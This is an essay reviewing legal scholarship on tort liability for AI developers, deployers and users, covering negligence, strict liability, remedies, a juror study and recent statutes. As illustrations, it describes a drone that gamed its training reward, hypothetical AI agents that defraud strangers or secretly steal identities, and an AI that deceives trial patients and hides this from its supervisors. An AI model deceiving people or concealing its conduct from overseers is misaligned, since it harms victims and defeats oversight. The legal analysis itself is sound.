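In *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), Abbott calls the negligence rule for machines the least important part of his argument about torts. He argues that once machines are much safer than people and practical to use, courts should judge people by what a machine would have done. His 2018 article gives the example of a driver travelling at 40 miles per hour when a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead. If a self-driving version of the car would have stopped in 100 feet, the driver would be liable for hitting the child, even if no human could have stopped in time.

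Abbott cites *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837) as precedent, in which an English court refused to apply a lower standard to a defendant of below-normal intelligence. The victim's injury is the same whether or not the defendant was capable of doing better. Abbott would limit his rule to cases where the injured person shows that using a machine was practicable. For instance, drivers would not have to buy a perfectly safe car that cost $1 million.

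*The Reasonable Robot Standard* (Conklin, 2020), a largely favourable review of the book, extends the idea to medicine. A doctor who missed a tumour on an X-ray could be liable for not using AI, even if most doctors would have missed it too.

*Vaughan* is weak support for going this far, because it holds an unusually limited person to a level of care that most people can manage. Abbott would eventually hold everyone to a level that nobody can reach. He acknowledges that this would amount to strict liability for people, and in his book he calls on the courts to make the change. He thinks legislation may be a better way to adopt the negligence rule for machines, partly because it would be faster, though courts could adopt that rule too. Courts could also take a smaller step with human drivers under existing law and let a jury find that a reasonable person would have used the self-driving car.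 Abbott dislikes this option because it could penalise a driver who crashed on black ice, where the computer might have done worse.

### The people who use AI and the people who build it

In much of medicine and finance, AI advises a person who then makes the decision. Courts ordinarily expect a doctor to understand her tools well enough to use them carefully. Selbst (2020) argues in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that AI undermines this expectation. A diagnostic model is valuable because it finds patterns that doctors cannot see, so a doctor may be unable to tell whether a surprising recommendation is an error or an insight. Partly automated cars pose a different problem, because people find it hard to stay alert while a machine drives.

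Negligence law does not hold people liable for harm they could not have prevented by taking more care. AI might therefore reduce the number of injuries while leaving those still injured with no one to sue in negligence. Selbst does not think products liability is a full answer, because professionals could then escape their own duties by "buying a fancier computer". Courts usually learn over time what careful use of a new technology looks like, but he expects corporate secrecy and the speed of AI development to make this difficult without legislation.

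He may underestimate what courts can require of institutions. A hospital can measure how often a model is wrong without understanding any particular error, and using a model it had never tested on its own patients might be careless. Some patients would then have a claim, though not those whom a well-tested model misdiagnoses. If courts also adopted Abbott's standard for people, doctors would have a strong incentive to defer to the model. A doctor who wrongly overruled it would be liable for doing worse than the machine, while one who followed its bad advice could argue that the error was impossible to spot.

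Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, considers how to judge AI developers. In a malpractice case against a doctor or lawyer, the jury decides only whether the defendant departed from the profession's customary practices. It cannot find those practices themselves careless, although it could in an ordinary negligence case. Choi thinks this special treatment makes sense for work that meets three conditions: it requires judgment because the science is uncertain, it often turns out badly for that reason, and society depends on it.

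He is not convinced that AI development qualifies. Developers use judgment in choosing training data and the settings that control learning, but he thinks their range of choices is fairly narrow and that experts may come to agree on standards. In 2024 he also thought AI was not yet essential to society. He therefore favours strict liability for now. As AI becomes part of ordinary life, he would have courts replace it with malpractice for work that still depends on contested judgment, and with ordinary negligence wherever experts agree.

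Choi also objects that products liability treats an AI system as an object and neglects the human work behind it. Sharkey replies that plaintiffs can use evidence of that work. A manufacturing defect often comes from a human error, and a family could point to badly cleaned training data or inadequate testing to support a claim that a chatbot was defective. This answers the objection about evidence, but the jury in a products case must still decide whether the chatbot was defective, and a developer can test too little and still produce a chatbot without a defect.

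A malpractice standard would be risky for the most advanced models, because only a handful of companies build them. If all those companies skipped the same safety test, skipping it would be the custom, and a jury could not call it careless.

### Extending negligence

Ramakrishnan would keep the ordinary standard of reasonable care and apply it to everything the developer did. A jury could then consider a model's design together with its testing and monitoring, which is useful because the precautions depend on one another. For example, a company whose software reliably flags dangerous conversations may need fewer staff to read them.

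He also thinks negligence takes better account of benefits the developer cannot charge for. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model for finding software flaws is worth $10 million to society, of which the developer earns $2 million, and that criminals will use it to do $5 million of damage despite every reasonable safeguard. If the developer had to pay for all the damage, it would lose $3 million by releasing the model and would withhold it, although society would be $5 million better off with it. Under negligence, the developer could release the model with those safeguards and owe nothing, but the criminals' victims would bear the $5 million loss themselves.

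Existing negligence law also leaves some victims of careless developers without a claim. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a user tells an AI agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent defrauds a stranger to do it. A human employee who did this would be committing the tort of deceit. But the agent is not a legal person, and neither the user nor the developer meant to deceive anyone. If the stranger sued the developer for negligence, perhaps for failing to test the agent for dishonesty, she would lose, because her loss is purely economic and the developer owed her no duty to prevent it.

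In the leading case, *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a firm of accountants carelessly prepared an audit report, and a company that relied on it lost money by lending to the firm's client. New York's highest court denied the lender's negligence claim because the lender had no special relationship with the accountants. Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with a stock trader whose pet parrot escapes and says intelligent-sounding things about the market. Someone who invests on the parrot's advice cannot sue the trader. Ramakrishnan thinks an AI agent that commits fraud is obviously different, but current doctrine treats its developer like the parrot's owner.

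A general duty to avoid causing financial loss or distress would go too far. For example, it might make a company liable for retiring a chatbot that users had grown attached to. Ramakrishnan instead proposes a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it. A stranger defrauded by such an agent would still have to prove that the developer had been careless.

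Ramakrishnan calls his proposals "modest but principled" extensions of existing law, a phrase he takes from an English judgment. He cites *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let fraud victims sue an investment bank for failing to supervise an employee. The dissent noted that the victims' loss was purely economic, but the majority stressed that the bank knew or should have known that the employee might commit fraud.

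The case only partly supports Ramakrishnan. The bank allegedly had warning signs about one person it could supervise, while a developer may know only that models like its own sometimes deceive people in tests. Ramakrishnan replies that the developer's connection to the fraud is closer, because it made the agent rather than merely hiring it. He also points to AI companies' promises to governments to guard against such behaviour. Courts sometimes hold people to promises that others have relied on, but he admits that a fraud victim could seldom show she had relied on these.

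The new duty is therefore a larger change than "modest" suggests, although judges have made larger ones, including strict products liability. It could also lead to more duties. Ramakrishnan considers similar ones for agents that make unauthorised contracts or reveal private information, and concedes that the privacy duty would require "aggressive" development of the law by judges.

His other proposal would let a jury infer a developer's carelessness from a clear malfunction alone, such as a model encouraging a user to commit suicide. Plaintiffs could then prove carelessness without expert witnesses, who may be hard to find because many independent specialists used to work for the leading AI companies or depend on them for access to models. This proposal is closer to existing law, since courts already allow similar inferences under *res ipsa loquitur* and in products cases.

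*Res ipsa loquitur* is difficult to apply to AI because it covers accidents that do not normally happen without negligence, and even a carefully built model may occasionally do something terrible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careless developers' models malfunction ten times as often as careful developers' models, but careful developers handle nine-tenths of all conversations. Then only about 53% of malfunctions come from careless developers. If careless developers' models malfunction only five times as often, the figure drops to about 36%, and most of the developers facing a jury would have done nothing wrong.

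Traynor argued in the Coca-Cola case that courts should impose strict liability openly instead of letting juries infer negligence, and his objection applies here too. Ramakrishnan's proposal is milder than Traynor's, because a developer could still win by persuading the jury that it had taken reasonable care. But he also considers a stronger version in which the developer would have to prove this, which might be hard for a company that could not explain its model's behaviour.

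## Which problems are said to need a legislature?

Even if courts let juries infer carelessness from a malfunction, an injured person must still prove that the carelessness caused the injury, and the judge must choose a remedy. Some harms would also cost more than any developer could pay, and the threat of lawsuits may discourage developers from looking for dangers. Scholars disagree about how many of these problems judges can handle.

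### Ordering a machine to behave

*Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey 2019) begins with a self-flying drone that engineers were training to head for the centre of a circle. It improved at first, but then started turning away and leaving the circle whenever it neared the edge. The engineers eventually realised that whenever the drone had flown out during tests, they had switched it off and someone had carried it back inside. The drone had learned that leaving the circle was the best way to reach the centre when it was near the edge.

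Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, both then at Stanford Law School, study what a court should award or order once a claimant has won. They divide the harm robots cause into six types. Some is unavoidable, since even good self-driving cars will kill people. Some is deliberate, because the machine picks the least bad of several options. Other harm comes from defects, such as a failure to recognise a stop sign covered in graffiti, from misuse, or from behaviour nobody foresaw, like the drone's. The last type is systemic harm, such as bias against a whole group.

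Money can compensate victims of any of these, but courts also use it to deter. People avoid punishment partly because they are risk-averse and dislike the thought of prison. A machine responds to a penalty only if its calculations include one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a delivery robot saves $2 by crossing a playground, with a one in 10,000 chance of an injury that would cost its owner $30,000. The expected cost of $3 exceeds the saving, but the robot will keep taking the shortcut until someone adds that cost to its calculations. Damages therefore have to prompt the owner or designer to change the robot, though that person may have done nothing wrong and may not know how to correct it.

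Injunctions, which order a defendant to do something or stop doing it, are also hard to apply to AI. Lemley and Casey point out that someone must translate the order into code before a robot can obey it, which is especially hard when the system keeps learning. Engineers ordered to keep the drone inside the circle would have had to design new rewards, and the drone might have found another shortcut.

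Part of this argument is out of date, because a developer can now put a judge's order into a chatbot's system prompt in ordinary English. But the chatbot may still occasionally fail to follow it, and the judge would have to decide how many failures amount to contempt of court. The judge could instead order the company to bring dangerous replies below a stated rate and report its test results. American judges have supervised prisons and school districts for years under similarly detailed orders.

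Lemley and Casey also raise the possibility of a "robot death penalty", in which a court permanently shuts down a system. This remedy suits a factory robot better than a foundation model. Shutting down a model would cut off every business that relied on it, and no order could recall copies that people had already downloaded.

Judges could make many of these changes themselves, since they developed much of the law of remedies. Lemley and Casey suggest that the law might also focus less on moral guilt and more on no-fault compensation. Courts could move toward this by imposing strict liability, but a scheme of fixed benefits like Logue's would need a statute.

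In *You Might Be a Robot* (2019), Casey and Lemley are wary of statutes about AI because nobody has a good definition of it. They complain that California's legislature defined "bot" too broadly when it tried to stop online influence campaigns, and that federal vehicle standards presume a human driver. They would regulate behaviour instead of types of machine. Where the law must distinguish robots from other things, they think courts are generally better placed than legislators to do so case by case. If a fixed definition is necessary, they would have regulators write it and keep it short-lived. This is a good argument against statutes that single out AI, but it doesn't apply to a statute that changes a general rule, such as who pays when one of several defendants is bankrupt.

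### Tracing an injury to somebody's choice

Suppose a chatbot gives a woman dangerous medical advice, and its developer had carelessly skipped a round of safety tests. To win a negligence claim, she must show that the tests would probably have prevented her injury by leading the developer to find the fault and either fix it or withhold the model. If the deployer had rewritten the system prompt, she would need separate proof that the change contributed to her injury. The deployer might reply that she had ignored a warning.

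Gabriel Weil, a law professor, treats this difficulty as a reason for strict liability. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the rules on causation when those rules would defeat a whole class of deserving claimants. When a company has failed to warn of a danger, for example, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after taking double the maximum dose of a drug on a naval hospital's instructions. Calabresi, by then a judge, reasoned that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, this is enough to support a finding that the act caused it. The same reasoning could help the family of a chatbot user who died by suicide, if the developer had cut short its tests for that risk.

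Courts may find it harder to help a claimant who cannot identify the model involved. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court allowed women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy to recover damages from its manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share. But those manufacturers had all used the same formula, whereas AI models differ in how much they help criminals, so market share would be a poor guide to which model had assisted a cyberattack. Ramakrishnan notes that the difficulty of identifying the model can reward risky behaviour. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log how people use it, while one that publishes the weights leaves victims with less evidence.

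In a November 2026 study, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested how jurors might divide blame. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each of them two of four stories, about a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the AI's deployer, its user and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

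Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both stories, 69 (36%) blamed the AI at least once. Three of them gave the same answer about the manuscript, assigning 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When they could no longer blame the AI, one moved its whole share to the deployer. Another spread it proportionally, which left the victim with 12%. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and cut the deployer's to 30%. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, the deployer did not absorb the AI's full share, and some blame moved to the victim or the user. In 26 of the 95 answers that could be compared with a proportional split, the victim or user ended up with noticeably more blame than that split would have given them.

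Some of these participants may have been right, because in two of the stories the deployer had not contributed to the harm. Participants also worked from short descriptions, without lawyers or other jurors. And the study treated developer and deployer as one company, on the theory that they can settle their shares by contract, so it doesn't show how jurors would choose between them.

The victim's share of the fault can greatly affect the award. In a state that deducts that share, raising it from 10% to 25% would reduce the award for a $100,000 injury from $90,000 to $75,000. A few states award nothing if the victim was at fault at all, and others award nothing once the victim's share reaches about half. In the last stage of the study, participants learned one pair of rules and saw on a calculator what their percentages would mean in dollars. They rarely changed their findings to preserve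 the victim's award. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a legal cut-off after participants learned about it, against 3 of 131 in a comparison group. One participant reduced a victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to avoid the cut-off. But participants had assigned the victim of the weight-loss plan an average of 64% of the fault, and nearly all who put a victim over the cut-off left the victim there.

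Nguyen and colleagues propose a statute that would make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable, so that the victim could collect the full award from either. Suppose the victim of a $100,000 injury is 10% at fault, the deployer 30%, and a penniless user 60%. If each defendant owes only its own share, the victim gets $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the deployer must pay $90,000. The statute would not help a victim whom jurors had blamed in the AI's place. But courts often cannot make this change themselves, because many states have set the rules for dividing damages by statute. Nevada and Oregon already impose joint and several liability for certain toxic spills. From January 2027, Colorado will instead divide fault between developers and deployers in some discrimination suits over automated decisions.

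The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes companies that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence, and if the defendant does not comply, the court must presume that the product is defective. The court must also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions. American claimants already get documents through discovery, so they would gain more from the presumptions than from the disclosure rule. American judges have created some similar presumptions, but claimants cannot be sure that a court will extend them to AI.

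### Harm too large to pay for

A company cannot lose more than it owns, so the threat of damages becomes weaker as an accident gets larger. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth $5 billion whose model has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety programmes.

| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to society | Developer's expected loss under strict liability |
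|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one but prevents another $800 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, however, the basic programme is best for the developer. The developer's spending and expected loss total $60 million with the basic programme, $75 million with the advanced one and $205 million with the comprehensive one.

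Ramakrishnan argues that negligence provides a better incentive, because a careful developer may owe nothing. If juries would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would choose it, because it would cost only $50 million in total. But the incentive is limited. On his figures, if juries would accept only the comprehensive programme, the developer would still save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence does not solve the problem, and adds that a developer already facing a ruinous claim might take even greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive it.

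Weil agrees that compensation cannot deter the largest harms, but he favours strict liability combined with a new use of punitive damages. One reason he gives in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) is that courts ask narrow questions about care. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk. He expects them to ask whether an AI company followed established safety practices without asking whether it should have built the system at all. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law can cover the decision to build a system. He cites a 2014 case in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

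Weil's punitive damages would apply to near misses. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he imagines an AI system that recruits patients for a drug trial by deceiving them and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury finds that deploying such a deceptive system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each patient would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages, so the developer would pay for the catastrophic risk while it still had the money.

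The award depends heavily on a risk that nobody knows how to measure. If the jury put it at 0.02%, each patient would receive $2 million instead. Weil accepts that this is a serious problem, but replies that regulators must also estimate such risks, and must do so before they have seen how the system fails. The scheme also works only if near misses happen. Weil acknowledges that a developer might fix the faults that cause small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely.

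In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil says courts could adopt part of his plan, strict liability, by treating the training and deployment of unpredictable AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. Courts could also change the rules on punitive damages, which usually require malice or recklessness, but he thinks legislation is more likely and sees no way for courts to make an exception for AI alone. Only a legislature could announce the rules before anyone is hurt or require developers to carry insurance. He warns readers not to take his argument for liability as an argument for judge-made law.

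A statute might not be enough for the punitive damages either. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that the Constitution's guarantee of due process will rarely permit punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. The ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1. A legislature could give companies clearer notice of such awards, but it could not override the constitutional limit.

Compulsory insurance avoids that obstacle. A developer would have to convince an insurer that its system was safe enough to cover, and Weil expects insurers to be more cautious than developers. But an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, so its incentive to be cautious also weakens for the largest disasters. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers legislators a model bill that would make the most advanced developers strictly liable for catastrophes.

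### What companies choose not to find out

Ramakrishnan also wants regulation because he worries that lawsuits discourage research into risks. The problem affects many products, but he finds it especially troubling for AI because so much of the expertise is inside the companies. Strict liability would not solve the problem. A company could not defend itself by showing it had taken care, so proof that its model causes harm would cost it even more.

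Sharkey's opposing claim, that lawsuits produce information about risks, has better support than the fracking example. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds that found private lawyers' investigations had helped to start car recalls. The Raine family's complaint also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. Lawsuits may well be good at exposing what a company knows, or at least how little it tested. They cannot produce the results of a test the company never ran, but a regulator can require the test before release.

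Legislatures could also change the incentives within tort law. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate and disclose harm, or that do not hire independent experts to look for it. After a catastrophe, directors might have to pay personally if the company had not used such experts, or had omitted a precaution that a comparable developer took. He doubts any of this would be enough. He wants a law that requires developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and that lets officials or independent experts check that they do. Tort law would remain as a backstop, because companies might capture the regulator or know far more than it does.

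In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He thought detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now says these capabilities are emerging. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one had reached that point.

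Weil is more optimistic about liability. He argues that regulators can enforce known safety practices but are bad at making companies discover new ones, whereas strict liability rewards any discovery that prevents harm. This is a good reply when a company already knows it has a problem and needs a solution, but a weaker one when the company does not know and would rather not find out.

### What legislatures have done

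California's AB 316, passed in 2025, prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that someone else was at fault. AB 316 may change little in practice, because Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer claimed in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. Another California law from 2025, SB 243, goes further by creating a right to sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots.

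The federal AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under principles drawn from products liability. Claimants could then avoid having to argue over whether software is a product. The bill was still a proposal according to Ramakrishnan's article, which covers events up to July 2026. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

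Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for cases in which nobody was provably careless. Suppose an AI agent secretly steals people's identities to make money for its user. The bill would make the developer liable if a human would have committed a tort by doing the same thing, and if neither the user nor any firm that modified the model intended or could have foreseen the theft. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty would cover some of the same cases, but only where the developer was careless.

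Kevin Frazier, in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), objects to relying on either state legislatures or courts. He argues that judges without technical expertise could shape the industry in ways they did not intend, and that small companies would struggle to follow dozens of state laws. He wants Congress to set uniform rules. Weil replies that strict liability gives companies the same basic incentive in every state, because it does not require specific precautions. That is true only if the states adopt similar versions of strict liability.

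Congress could also decide whether disclaimers in software contracts remain valid. Dean Ball notes in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products as strict liability developed, but that those for software survive. Judges could throw those out too. The disclaimers would not normally bind a bystander who never accepted the contract.

Even a new federal regulator's decisions would not necessarily bind juries. In most negligence cases, complying with a safety regulation is evidence of care but does not prevent a jury from finding the defendant careless. Jurors could therefore reject a safety test that specialists had approved, unless Congress blocked such suits, as it has for some medical devices. Jurors have the advantage of knowing how the system failed, but they hear about one injury at a time and may give too little weight to the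 people the same design has helped.
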